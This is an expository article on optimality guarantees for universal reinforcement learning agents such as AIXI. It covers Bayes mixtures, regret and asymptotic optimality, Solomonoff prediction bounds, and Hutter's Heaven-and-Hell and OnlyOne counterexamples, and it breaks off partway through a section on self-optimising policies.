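# Optimality guarantees for universal reinforcement learning agents and the limits of reward bounds

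## What is a universal agent, and what could be guaranteed about it?

A universal agent is a mathematical model of a decision-maker meant to learn to act well in any environment from a very large class, usually all environments that a computer program could simulate. The standard example is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* in April 2000. AIXI combines two older theories. Sequential decision theory gives the best actions for an agent that knows how its environment behaves. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, gives a way to predict how a sequence will continue when its source is unknown. One might expect an agent that combines the two to do about as well as one that knew its environment from the start, apart from some reward lost while learning. Optimality guarantees are theorems of roughly that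 kind, and the first difficulty is finding one that is both true and useful.

### The cycle of action and reward

At each time step $t$, the agent chooses an action $a_t$, and the environment then returns an observation $o_t$ and a numerical reward $r_t$. Jan Leike, whose doctoral thesis is the fullest treatment of the optimality question, gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor movements and data packets, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward might come from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal.

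The history $h_{<t} = a_1 o_1 r_1 \dots a_{t-1} o_{t-1} r_{t-1}$ lists every action, observation and reward before step $t$. A policy maps each history to the next action (a deterministic policy) or to probabilities over actions (a stochastic policy). An environment gives the probability of the next observation and reward, given the history and the action just taken. Both the policy and the environment may depend on the whole history. $\mu$ denotes the true environment, which the agent does not know, and $\nu$ denotes any environment that might be the true one.

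Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, makes assumptions that are standard in this literature. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the sets of possible actions, observations and rewards are finite. The true environment belongs to a countable class $\mathcal{M}$ of candidates. Leike argues that this assumption is weak if $\mathcal{M}$ contains every computable environment, since nothing in current physics suggests that the universe is incomputable. The model also keeps the agent outside its environment, so the two affect each other only through actions and percepts (a percept is an observation together with its reward). This is accurate for a chess program but less accurate for a robot, because the robot's processor is part of its physical environment.

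Most work on reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, uses a much narrower kind of environment called a Markov decision process, or MDP. In an MDP, the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action. Observations are then called states, because the current one contains all the relevant information about the past. A door that opens only if the agent pressed a certain button a thousand steps ago breaks this condition, unless something visible at the door shows whether the button was pressed. Treating the entire history as the state makes any environment an MDP, but then no state ever occurs twice, and learning algorithms for MDPs typically depend on visiting each state many times.

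An MDP is ergodic if the agent reaches every state from every other in a finite expected time, whatever policy it follows. For example, an MDP with two rooms joined by an open door is not ergodic, because an agent that chooses to sit still never sees the second room. It is still "weakly communicating", a weaker condition that requires only that *some* policy lead from each state to each other state. If a wind carries the agent into the other room with probability one tenth at every step, the MDP becomes ergodic, because the expected wait to change rooms is at most ten steps even for an agent that sits still. If instead the door locks behind the agent and the second room gives less reward than the first, the second room is a trap, meaning a part of the environment that the agent cannot leave and where it gets less reward than it could have had.

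In general reinforcement learning, environments can contain traps, hide information and depend on the entire past. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) attributes the difficulty of proving objective guarantees to this generality, because an agent that must cope with a vast range of environments cannot rely on the Markov property or similar simplifications.

### Adding up reward

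To compare policies one needs a single number for how well a policy does in an environment. That number is its value, the reward it can expect from a given history on. Hutter's early papers give the agent a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps and take the expected sum $r_t + \dots + r_m$. Without a fixed lifetime the sum may be infinite, and the usual remedy is discounting. Each step $k$ gets a weight $\gamma_k \ge 0$, the weights have a finite total, and $\Gamma_t = \gamma_t + \gamma_{t+1} + \dots$ is the weight still to come at step $t$. The value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ is then

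$$V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\, \mathbb{E}_\nu^\pi\big[\gamma_t r_t + \gamma_{t+1} r_{t+1} + \dots \big],$$

where the expectation takes the history $h_{<t}$ as given. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps the value between 0 and 1 at every step.

Take the rewards 1, 0, 1, followed by 0 for ever. With a lifetime of three steps their value is 2. With geometric discounting, $\gamma_k = \gamma^k$, and a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.5$, the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. They sum to 1, and the value at the start is

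$$\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac14 \cdot 0 + \tfrac18 \cdot 1 = 0.625.$$

After the first step, the agent's remaining rewards are 0, 1, 0, 0, … The remaining weight is 1/2, so the value is now $(1/8)/(1/2) = 0.25$. If the rewards had been 1, 0, 1 and then 1 forever, the value at the start would have been 0.75. All the rewards after step three would have contributed only an eighth of the maximum possible value.

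The effective horizon measures this short-sightedness. It is the number of future steps that carry all but a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining weight:

$$H_t(\varepsilon) = \min\{k : \Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t \le \varepsilon\}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the horizon is 7 steps for $\gamma = 0.5$ and 459 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$. Under geometric discounting, the horizon stays the same as the agent ages. Under power discounting, such as $\gamma_k = 1/k^2$, it grows in proportion to the agent's age, so an agent that has lived a thousand steps puts about half of its remaining weight on the next thousand. Discount functions in between give horizons that grow more slowly than time. These differences matter because several theorems about universal agents hold for one kind of horizon and fail for another.

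The optimal value $V_\nu^*$ is the highest value that any policy achieves in $\nu$, and a policy that achieves it on every history is optimal for $\nu$. An agent that knows the environment can find such a policy by planning, without any learning. If its lifetime is fixed, it can start from the last step, pick the best action for each possible history, and work backwards, although the calculation may be enormous.

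### From the Bayes mixture to AIXI

An agent that does not know its environment can spread its belief over all the candidates. Let $w(\nu)$ be a prior, a set of positive weights over $\mathcal{M}$ that sum to 1. The Bayes mixture $\xi$ is the average of all the environments with these weights:

$$\xi(\text{percepts given actions}) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\, \nu(\text{percepts given actions}).$$

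Suppose $\mathcal{M}$ contains two environments, each with weight 1/2. Pressing a button gives reward 1 with probability 0.8 in the first environment and 0.2 in the second. Under the mixture, the first press gives reward 1 with probability 0.5. If it does, Bayes' rule shifts the weights to 0.8 and 0.2, and the probability that the next press gives reward 1 rises to $0.8 \cdot 0.8 + 0.2 \cdot 0.2 = 0.68$.

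The mixture is formally an environment itself, so an agent can plan in it as if it were the true one. The policy with the highest value in the mixture is the Bayes-optimal policy. It needs no separate rule for exploration, meaning trying actions in order to learn from them, because planning in the mixture already accounts for how percepts will change the weights and hence later actions. The agent explores only when it expects the information to bring in more reward than it gives up by exploring.

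For a universal agent, the class must be very large, and the prior must give some weight to every environment in it. The theory bases these weights on simplicity, measured by Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of an object $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a description of $x$ on a fixed universal computer. A string of a million ones has low complexity, while a typical string of a million coin flips has no description much shorter than itself.

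A universal prior gives positive weight to every environment in the computable class, and usually more to those with shorter programs. The usual choice is $w(\nu) = 2^{-K(\nu)}$, under which an environment that needs ten more bits to describe gets about a thousandth of the weight. Changing the universal computer changes $K$ by at most a constant, but that constant can greatly affect the agent's behavior.

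AIXI is the Bayes-optimal policy for a universal prior. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, writes it in one line for an agent with lifetime $m$:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \max_{a_{t+1}} \sum_{e_{t+1}} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \big[r_t + \dots + r_m\big] \sum_{q \in Q} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Here $e_t$ is short for the percept $o_t r_t$, $q$ is a program and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. For each possible sequence of actions and percepts that runs from the first step to the last and begins with what has happened so far, $Q$ is the set of programs that output exactly those percepts when run on the universal computer with those actions as input. Each program in $Q$ contributes $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so a program one bit longer counts half as much. Programs that contradict the agent's experience drop out of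 the sum, which is the only way the agent learns. The bracket holds the reward still to come in the sequence. The alternating maxima and sums represent planning, in which the agent chooses an action, averages over what might follow, chooses again, and so on to the end of its life. Hutter compares this to minimax search in chess, with an average in place of the opponent's best reply.

The programs are deterministic, but noisy environments need no separate treatment because each is a mixture of deterministic ones. Summing over programs gives the same mixture, up to a constant factor, as summing over environments with weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$.

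AIXI cannot be computed, because its inner sum runs over infinitely many programs and no algorithm can decide in general whether a given program will ever produce a given output. It is therefore a reference point for what an agent could do with unlimited computation. AIXI is also no longer the only universal agent. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) uses "universal agents" for a family of agents in general reinforcement learning, most of which plan with an explicit model of the environment, as AIXI does.

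### The parts of a guarantee

We can prove that an agent is optimal only after specifying a class of environments and a standard to compare the agent with. We must also specify how fast the agent approaches that standard, or at least that it reaches it in the limit.

A result for small environments shows what a complete guarantee looks like. Leike quotes a theorem of Auer and colleagues for ergodic MDPs with $S$ states, $A$ actions and diameter $d$ (roughly, the number of steps needed to get from one state to another). By time $t$, their algorithm's total reward falls short of that of the best policy for the true MDP by at most on the order of $dS\sqrt{At}$, up to logarithmic factors. With 20 states, 4 actions and a diameter of 10, this comes to $400\sqrt{t}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on the average shortfall per step drops below 0.1 after 16 million steps. That is slow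 for such a small environment, but we can calculate how long to wait from this bound, which we can't do from a limit alone.

Optimality can also mean that no other policy does better on average over the class of environments, rather than that the agent matches the best policy for the true environment. AIXI is optimal by definition in this average sense. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment, but no other agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's own prior.

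The order of the quantifiers matters as much as any of this. For every multiple-choice exam there is an answer sheet that gets full marks, and this is no help to a student who has to fill in one sheet before knowing which exam it is. In the same way, "for every environment there is a policy that does well" is close to empty, because each environment has its own optimal policy. A guarantee for a learning agent has to say that there is *one* policy that does well in *every* environment of the class. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, writes down the natural version of this demand. There should be a single policy $\pi$ such that, for every environment $\mu$ in the class and every rival policy $\pi'$,

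$$V_{\mu}^{\pi} \ge V_{\mu}^{\pi'} - o(m),$$

where the values are total expected rewards over a lifetime of $m$ steps and $o(m)$ is a correction that grows more slowly than $m$. The rival may be tailor-made for $\mu$. The policy $\pi$ may not.

The main notions of optimality are variations on this demand. In the table, regret is the expected reward lost by step $m$ compared with the best policy for the true environment,

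$$R_m(\pi,\mu) = \max_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi'}\big[r_1 + \dots + r_m\big] - \mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi}\big[r_1 + \dots + r_m\big],$$

and $\Delta_t = V_\mu^*(h_{<t}) - V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t})$ is the gap in discounted value at step $t$, on the history that the agent itself has produced. Apart from Pareto optimality, which compares policies across the whole class at once, each condition must hold for every $\mu$ in the class.

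| Notion | What it asks of the policy $\pi$ | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Sublinear regret | Lost reward grows more slowly than time | $R_m(\pi,\mu)/m \to 0$ |
| Pareto optimality | No other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one | no $\pi'$ with $V_\nu^{\pi'} \ge V_\nu^{\pi}$ for all $\nu$ and $V_\nu^{\pi'} > V_\nu^{\pi}$ for some $\nu$ |
| Self-optimisation | Average reward over the lifetime approaches the best possible average as the lifetime $m$ grows | $\frac{1}{m}V_\mu^{*} - \frac{1}{m}V_\mu^{\pi} \to 0$, with values summed over $m$ steps |
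| Strong asymptotic optimality | The gap in value disappears | $\Delta_t \to 0$ with probability 1 |
| Asymptotic optimality in mean | The expected gap disappears | $\mathbb{E}[\Delta_t] \to 0$ |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | The gap, averaged over time, disappears | $\frac{1}{t}(\Delta_1 + \dots + \Delta_t) \to 0$ with probability 1 |

Sublinear regret and self-optimisation are closely related. Both compare the agent's reward with that of a policy that was optimal from the first step. One difference is that self-optimisation allows the agent to use a different policy for each lifetime $m$, as AIXI with a fixed lifetime does.

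Asymptotic optimality is less strict than regret because it compares the agent with the best policy from the agent's present situation. If a robot wrecks its arm at step three, regret still includes all the reward it could have earned with a working arm, whereas asymptotic optimality compares the robot with the best policy for a robot with a wrecked arm. Discounting makes the standard easier still to meet. At $\gamma = 0.5$, a policy that plans well for the next seven steps is within 0.01 of the optimal value.

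The strong, mean and weak versions differ in the mistakes they allow. Suppose the gap is 1/2 on some steps and 0 on all others.

- If the bad steps are steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, they take up a vanishing share of the agent's time. The policy is weakly asymptotically optimal. It fails the other two tests, because the gap comes back for ever and does so on a fixed timetable.
- If each step $t$ is bad with probability $1/t$, independently of the rest, the expected gap goes to zero and the policy passes the test in mean. With probability 1 there are still infinitely many bad steps, so it fails the strong test.
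- If the whole stretch from step $2^n$ to step $2^{n+1}$ is bad with probability $1/n$, again independently, the expected gap still goes to zero. But infinitely many of these ever longer stretches turn out bad, and each pulls the time average back up to at least about 1/4. The policy passes in mean and fails the weak test.

So neither the weak version nor the version in mean implies the other, while the strong version implies both.

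Hutter at first hoped for a much stronger guarantee for AIXI than any in this table. The April 2000 paper called an agent universal if it does not depend on the true environment and can solve any solvable problem and learn any learnable task. It called an agent universally optimal if no program can solve or learn significantly faster. Hutter wrote "We expect AIξ to be universally optimal", using the Greek-letter name for AIXI, and called this the paper's main claim. A few pages later, Hutter admitted that simple bounds on reward do not hold and that "we cannot have a proof if we don't know what to prove". The 2003 version kept both statements. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Hutter also made the more definite conjecture that AIXI is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. By 2009 Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal and that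 a variant of it is self-optimising in suitable classes, but did not think these results removed all doubt. By then, Hutter saw the main problem as finding "a sufficiently strong but still satisfiable optimality notion" rather than proving optimality.

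## Why can prediction errors be bounded when lost reward cannot?

Hutter's early confidence in AIXI rested largely on an analogy with prediction. Solomonoff's method for predicting sequences from unknown sources makes only slightly more errors than a predictor that knew the source all along, and the excess stays small as long as the source is simple. AIXI chooses its actions with the same kind of mixture, so Hutter expected in 2000 that no other agent would approach the best informed behaviour faster. The same paper contains two small examples where the analogy fails.

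### The bounds for prediction

Suppose a predictor sees bits $x_1, x_2, \dots$ one at a time, and before each bit it assigns a probability to the bit being 1. The bits come from a source $\mu$, a computable probability distribution that the predictor does not know. Solomonoff's predictor uses the Bayes mixture $\xi$ of all computable sources, in which each source $\nu$ has weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$. This is AIXI's mixture without the actions.

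Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the mixture's probabilities converge to the true ones. In the form that Hutter gives, and up to an additive constant,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\big(\xi(1 \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(1 \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \le \tfrac{1}{2} \ln 2 \cdot K(\mu).$$

The left side adds up the expected squared gap between the two probabilities over the whole infinite sequence. For a source with a complexity of 20 bits, less than three characters of ordinary text, the total is at most 6.9. The predictor is therefore expected to be off by 0.1 or more on at most 693 steps.

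The proof needs only the fact that $\xi$ contains $\mu$ with weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, and so gives every sequence at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$ times the probability that $\mu$ gives it. The logarithm of the ratio $\mu/\xi$ therefore never exceeds $K(\mu) \ln 2$, however long the sequence grows. This logarithm is a sum with one term per step, and in expectation each term is at least twice the squared gap at that step. The expected squared gaps over all steps therefore add up to at most $\frac{1}{2} K(\mu) \ln 2$.

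For deterministic sequences, such as the digits of $\pi$, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a simpler bound. If $K$ is the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \big(1 - \xi(x_t \mid x_{<t})\big) \le K \ln 2.$$

This also limits the number of errors if the predictor always predicts the more probable bit. It is wrong only when $\xi$ gave the true bit a probability of at most 1/2, so each error adds at least 1/2 to the sum. The predictor therefore makes at most $2K \ln 2$ errors, which Leike gives as about 1.4 times the length of the program. For a sequence with a complexity of 20 bits, the limit is about 28 errors.

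Counting the errors directly gives a slightly tighter bound. Each error eliminates all programs that fail to print the true bit, and these hold at least half of the remaining weight. The correct program keeps its weight of $2^{-20}$. More than 20 halvings would leave less than that, so there can be at most 20 errors.

The figure of 28 is looser because it comes from a formula that also covers noisy sources, where even a predictor that knows $\mu$ makes mistakes. Let each decision cost a loss between 0 and 1, depending on what the next symbol turns out to be. Write $L_n^\mu$ for the expected total loss over $n$ steps of a decision-maker who knows $\mu$, and $L_n^\xi$ for the loss of one who relies on the mixture. Hutter's loss bound is

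$$0 \le L_n^{\xi} - L_n^{\mu} \le 2 \ln 2 \cdot K(\mu) + 2\sqrt{L_n^{\mu} \ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)}.$$

If the informed predictor makes no errors, the square-root term disappears and the mixture makes at most about 28 errors. If the informed predictor errs on a tenth of all steps and $K(\mu)$ is 20, then after 10,000 steps it has made 1,000 errors and the mixture has made at most about 263 more. After a million steps the excess is at most about 2,400, or roughly one extra error in 400 steps. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* contains an early result of this kind, that Solomonoff's predictor makes finitely many errors if the informed predictor does.

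No other method could do much better. *Universal Learning Theory* (2011) points to a counting argument that errors on the order of $K(\mu)$ are unavoidable for most $\mu$. Consider all sequences that start with 20 arbitrary bits and continue with zeros. There are about a million of them, and any predictor makes at least 10 errors on average across them, because it gets half of the first 20 bits wrong.

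The bounds have two modest weaknesses. Leike notes that no finite-time guarantee holds for all universal computers, because $K(\mu)$ depends on which one is chosen. The bounds also limit the number of errors but not when they occur. A sequence of a million zeros followed by ones has a short program, and a predictor that has seen only zeros will almost certainly be wrong when the ones begin. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, adds that the mixture always assigns some probability to a surprise at step $t$, and assigns more when $t$ has a short description, as a million does. Hutter still thought it fair to say that, computation aside, sequence prediction had been solved in a universal way.

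### What makes prediction easy

The halving argument relies on two facts about prediction. First, a prediction doesn't change the sequence. The eleventh bit is the same whether the guess at the tenth was right or wrong, so each error adds only one unit of loss. Second, the predictor sees the true bit whatever it guessed. It can then work out how every other guess would have done and discard every program that got the bit wrong, including programs whose predictions it never followed.

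Many decisions share both features. Hutter's example is the choice between an umbrella and sunglasses. Neither choice affects the weather, and someone who takes the sunglasses and gets wet knows what the umbrella would have been worth. Hutter calls an environment passive if the agent's actions do not influence the events it has to predict. The reward may still depend on the action, as it does with the umbrella. Medical treatment and chess are not passive, because the wrong treatment can kill a patient and one bad move can lose the game.

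The guarantee we want for an agent, as described in the previous section, is that a single policy earns total reward within $o(m)$ of the best possible over a lifetime of $m$ steps in every environment of the class. The loss bound provides this guarantee for sequence prediction. If reward is one minus loss, the regret equals the excess loss, which grows at most like $\sqrt{m}$. Hutter's two examples show what happens to the guarantee when an environment lacks one of the two features.

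### Heaven and Hell

The first example has two environments and two actions, 0 and 1. In environment $\mu_1$, an agent whose first action is 1 gets reward 1 at every step for ever, and an agent whose first action is 0 gets reward 0 for ever. In environment $\mu_0$, the rewards are swapped. Later actions make no difference in either environment. Hutter calls the two outcomes heaven and hell. Each environment is an MDP with only three states: the start, heaven and hell.

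An agent that knows which environment it is in goes to heaven and collects $m$. A deterministic policy that does not depend on the environment must begin with action 0 or 1. If it begins with 1, its regret is 0 in $\mu_1$ and $m$ in $\mu_0$, and if it begins with 0, these values are swapped. Either way, it loses all the available reward in one of the environments, so its regret there is not $o(m)$.

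Tossing a coin softens this but doesn't change the rate. Suppose that a stochastic policy begins with action 1 with probability $p$. Then

$$R_m(\pi, \mu_1) = (1-p)\,m \qquad \text{and} \qquad R_m(\pi, \mu_0) = p\,m.$$

The two regrets add up to $m$, so the larger is at least $m/2$. The expected reward in the worse environment is therefore at most $m/2$, and a policy achieves that only by choosing its first action with a fair coin flip. With $k$ possible first actions, there are $k$ environments, one for each action that could lead to heaven. The policy's probabilities for these actions sum to 1, so at least one action has probability at most $1/k$. In the environment where that action leads to heaven, the expected reward is at most $m/k$. With ten actions and a lifetime of 1,000 steps, that is at most 100 units of reward out of 1,000.

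Using a different policy for each lifetime $m$, as self-optimisation allows, doesn't help. For every $m$, the chosen policy has a regret of at least $m/2$ in $\mu_0$ or in $\mu_1$. In at least one of these environments, this happens for infinitely many values of $m$, so the average loss there does not go to zero.

The agent in this example learns as fast as any agent could. After the first reward, it knows with certainty which environment it is in, and from the second step on a Bayesian agent gives the true environment a weight of 1. But it cannot use this knowledge, because all its remaining actions lead to the same reward. A longer life only makes the loss larger. More intelligence or computing power would not help either, because at the moment of choice even a perfect reasoner would have no information from which to work out the right action.

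The fatal choice can also come later, for example at step 1,000, after 999 steps that have nothing to do with the two doors. Even if the agent has learned everything else by then, its worst-case loss is still at least half of all the reward from step 1,000 on. Earlier experience helps only if it carries information about the doors, and the definition of a universal class doesn't ensure that it does.

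Both environments are also extremely simple, so a bound in terms of $K(\mu)$ cannot account for the lost reward. Both are computable, so they belong to the class of all computable environments, and no policy can have sublinear regret throughout that class. Leike calls a class learnable if some algorithm is guaranteed to have sublinear regret in it, and concludes from this example that the general reinforcement learning problem is not learnable.

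AIXI's first action is whichever one its prior favours, and Leike later exploited this dependence to build priors under which AIXI behaves very badly. Hutter argued that the example does not count against AIXI, since no other agent that is ignorant of the environment can do well in both cases. This correctly defends AIXI against its rivals, but it does not provide the guarantee about reward that was originally hoped for.

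### OnlyOne

Hutter's second example, OnlyOne, contains no trap. The agent has a large number $N$ of possible actions. One of them, $y^*$, brings reward 1 whenever the agent takes it, and all the others bring reward 0. There are no other observations, and the rule never changes. Each choice of $y^*$ gives a different environment. (Hutter restricts $y^*$ to actions with a complexity of about $\log_2 N$ bits, which most of them have anyway.)

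The agent can only try actions one at a time. It sees only zeros until it succeeds, so a deterministic policy tries actions in an order fixed in advance. If $y^*$ is the last new action in that order, the policy makes at least $N-1$ errors before finding it. With $N = 2^{20}$, that is 1,048,575 errors in an environment whose complexity is only about 20 bits. A predictor makes at most 28 errors on a deterministic sequence of the same complexity.

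A randomised search does better, but only by a factor of two. If the agent tries the actions in a random order, it makes $(N-1)/2$ errors on average, or about 524,000, wherever $y^*$ is. No policy has a lower expected number of errors in the worst case, because no policy can average fewer errors over all $N$ positions of $y^*$.

The halving argument fails here because an error gives so little information. In prediction, each error removes at least half of the remaining weight, but here the first error removes one candidate out of a million, which is about 1.4 millionths of a bit of information. In general, the number of errors can be on the order of $2^{K(\mu)}$, whereas the bound for prediction is proportional to $K(\mu)$.

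OnlyOne can also be described as a prediction problem. The source repeatedly prints the same symbol $y^*$ from an alphabet of a million symbols, and the predictor learns only whether its guess was right. If it could see the symbol after each guess, it would make at most one error. The actions in OnlyOne don't influence anything, so the example has the first feature of prediction and lacks only the second, feedback on guesses the predictor did not make. Heaven and Hell has that feedback, since the first reward also reveals where the other door led, but the agent can't choose a door again.

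In OnlyOne, the agent never needs to make another error once it has found $y^*$, so its regret stays below $N$ and its average loss per step goes to zero. A policy that tries every action in turn therefore has sublinear regret in every environment of the class, and formally satisfies the guarantee. In Heaven and Hell, however, regret grows by up to one unit at every step, and the average loss never shrinks.

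OnlyOne is still a serious problem for a useful guarantee. Hutter roughly envisaged a universal agent with inputs and outputs about $2^{16}$ bits long, a lifetime of about $2^{32}$ (four billion) steps, and $2^{65536}$ possible combinations of input and output. That is far too few steps to try every action once, so a bound of $2^{K(\mu)}$ errors allows the agent to be wrong for its whole life. Hutter concluded that no interesting bound on an agent's errors can depend on $K(\mu)$ alone. It must also use some other property of the environment or apply only to a restricted class of environments.

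Hutter also saw how such a crude bound could become useful. If the agent's early observations contain most of the information about the environment, in any form, the bound on later errors depends on the complexity that remains given those observations. For example, if an early observation reveals 17 of the 20 bits that identify $y^*$, eight candidates remain and the agent makes at most seven more errors. A teacher or a manual could shorten the search in this way. Such a hint would also solve Heaven and Hell if it came before the choice.

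Even in plain sequence prediction, nobody had shown by 2009 that AIXI does as well as Solomonoff's predictor. Suppose AIXI guesses the bits of a deterministic sequence and gets reward 1 for each correct guess. The reward reveals the true bit, so AIXI has all the information that Solomonoff's predictor has. But its mixture includes environments that may react to its guesses, and the halving argument does not carry over. Hutter could prove only that a version of AIXI that looks one step ahead makes at most on the order of $2^K$ errors. The proof guarantees only that each error eliminates at least one short program, when ideally it would eliminate half of them.

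For a sequence of 20 bits, this leaves a range from about 20 errors to about a million. Hutter strongly suspected that the true number is close to the lower end, because he had failed to construct any sequence on which AIXI does worse. He called an environment pseudo-passive if AIXI itself meets the guarantee in it. Passive environments ought to be pseudo-passive, but in 2009 Hutter still listed how well AIXI predicts among the important open problems.

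### Learning only about the actions taken

AIXI's mixture does converge to the truth in one sense, but this is not enough to bound lost reward, and the reason explains much of both examples. With the actions put back in, the mixture gives the probability of each percept given the history and the latest action. The convergence proof still holds, because the mixture contains the true environment with weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ whatever the actions are, and the same fixed bound applies to the total of the squared gaps. Hutter remarks that the actions are "pure spectators" in this proof.

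Leike states the consequence for value. For every policy $\pi$ and every environment $\mu$ in the class,

$$V_\xi^\pi(h_{<t}) - V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1,}$$

where the history $h_{<t}$ comes from following $\pi$ in $\mu$. The agent learns to estimate correctly how much reward its own policy will bring. This is on-policy convergence. It applies to any policy, good or bad, and it concerns only the policy that the agent actually follows. The optimal value $V_\mu^*$ doesn't appear in it.

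In both of Hutter's examples, an agent can predict very well and still lose a lot of reward. An agent in hell correctly forecasts a reward of 0 at every step. In OnlyOne, suppose that the agent starts with equal weights on all the million candidates and tries $y^*$ last. When $k$ candidates remain, it gives its next attempt a $1/k$ chance of success, but the true chance is 0 at every attempt except the last. The squared gaps between these chances add up to only about 0.64 over the whole search, well below the bound of 6.9, even though the agent fails about a million times in a row.

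The distinction matters even when nothing is irreversible and the search is short. Take an agent with two buttons. Button A always pays 0.5. Button B pays 1 every time in one environment and 0 every time in another, and the agent gives these environments weights of 0.4 and 0.6. Under geometric discounting with factor $\gamma$, pressing A for ever is worth 0.5. Trying B once, and then staying with whichever button is better, is worth

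$$0.4 \cdot 1 + 0.6 \cdot 0.5\,\gamma = 0.4 + 0.3\,\gamma.$$

This exceeds 0.5 only if $\gamma > 1/3$. At $\gamma = 0.3$, the Bayes-optimal agent presses A forever. Its forecasts for A are correct, but its estimate of 0.4 for B never changes because pressing A gives no evidence about B. If B actually gives a reward of 1, the agent loses 0.5 at every step, even though on-policy convergence holds.

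This cannot happen in prediction, because the predictor sees what the result of every alternative would have been. An acting agent has to try the alternatives itself. Leike observes that if the agent explores enough, it takes every action at least some of the time, so on-policy convergence applies to all of them. With the two buttons, a single press of B would be enough. In OnlyOne, exploring enough takes a million steps, and in Heaven and Hell it is impossible, since trying one door closes the other.

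### Counting wrong decisions instead of lost reward

Hutter's reply to the counterexamples was to change what one counts. Follow the agent along its own history. At each step, compare its action with the one that an agent who knew $\mu$ would take in the same situation, and count one error if they differ. Let $D_n$ be the expected number of errors in the first $n$ steps. If

$$D_n / n \to 0,$$

Hutter says that the agent can asymptotically learn the environment. The phrase "in the same situation" is crucial because it means the comparison starts from whatever bad state the learning agent has already reached, as with the robot's wrecked arm.

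In Heaven and Hell, the wrong first action now counts as one error. From the second step on, all actions are equally good, so the agent makes no further errors, and $D_n$ is at most 1 instead of growing with $n$. Hutter thought this fairer, since a single wrong decision deserves little blame when the information needed to decide correctly was missing.

The count can mislead where two actions are equally good or nearly so, because a tiny error in the estimates can then make the agent choose differently from the informed one while losing almost no value. Hutter suggests weighting each error by the value that the agent loses by it. If the weight is the total reward lost over the rest of the lifetime, the first action in Heaven and Hell again counts as $m$, and the weighted count is no easier to bound than lost reward. If it is the discounted value scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as in the gap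 $\Delta_t$ of the previous section, no single step can count for more than 1. Hutter's condition then becomes nearly the same as weak asymptotic optimality, which requires the average of the gaps to go to zero.

However, the condition no longer constrains how much reward the agent gets. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) gives the extreme case of an agent that destroys itself at the first step and then receives 0 reward forever, whatever it does. In every environment where this first step is possible and has that result, the agent meets even the strong version of asymptotic optimality, because from the second step on no other agent could do better in its position.

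Hutter's argument from fairness justifies excusing only unavoidable ignorance, but the new count also leaves out reward lost through carelessness if the careless act leaves the agent no further errors to make. Suppose the choice in Heaven and Hell comes at the second step, and the first observation is a sign that names the right door. An agent that reads the sign goes to heaven, while one that ignores it and picks a door at random ends up in hell half the time. The second agent had all the information it needed, yet its expected number of errors is 1/2, and in the limit its record is as good as the first agent's.

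The change does not help with OnlyOne, because the informed agent would take $y^*$ at every step, so every failed attempt still counts as an error. $D_n/n$ goes to zero, but it only begins to fall when the search ends, which on Hutter's scale may be long after the agent's lifetime. Hutter conceded that results of this type are often too weak to be useful in practice, though they "point in the right direction".

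The agent that always presses button A shows that the weaker condition can fail too. If B gives reward 1, then pressing A is a wrong decision at every step, so $D_n = n$. To rule out such cases, Hutter adds the condition that the environment is uniform, meaning that the mixture's error about the actions not taken is never more than a constant times its error about the action taken. No constant works for the two buttons, because the error is 0 for A and stays at 0.6 for B. For uniform environments, and for agents that look only a bounded number of steps ahead, Hutter reports that $D_n/n$, suitably weighted, goes to zero. But Hutter also says that some important environments are not uniform.

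Hutter still claimed that AIXI can asymptotically learn every environment "of relevance" if it looks far enough ahead. He left "of relevance" undefined in case the result failed in some strange environment. In a 2004 book, he restated the claim as a conjecture that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau refuted the conjecture in 2010. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) explains that the key step was to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

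## In which environments can lost reward be bounded?

One can still use lost reward as the measure by restricting the class of environments. Some restriction is necessary, because no policy has sublinear regret in both versions of Heaven and Hell. Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) that if any policy is self-optimising in a class, the Bayes-optimal policy for that class is too. A Bayesian agent therefore needs no restriction beyond the existence of such a policy.

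### Why the Bayes-optimal policy keeps up with any rival

The theorem assumes a countable class $\mathcal{M}$ and a prior that gives every environment $\nu$ in it a positive weight $w(\nu)$. Suppose there are policies $\tilde\pi_m$, one for each lifetime $m$, whose average regret $R_m(\tilde\pi_m,\nu)/m$ goes to zero as $m$ grows in every environment of the class. Then the average regret of $\pi^\xi_m$, the Bayes-optimal policy for lifetime $m$, does too. The policies $\tilde\pi_m$ may be tailored to the class, and the result holds even if nobody knows what they are.

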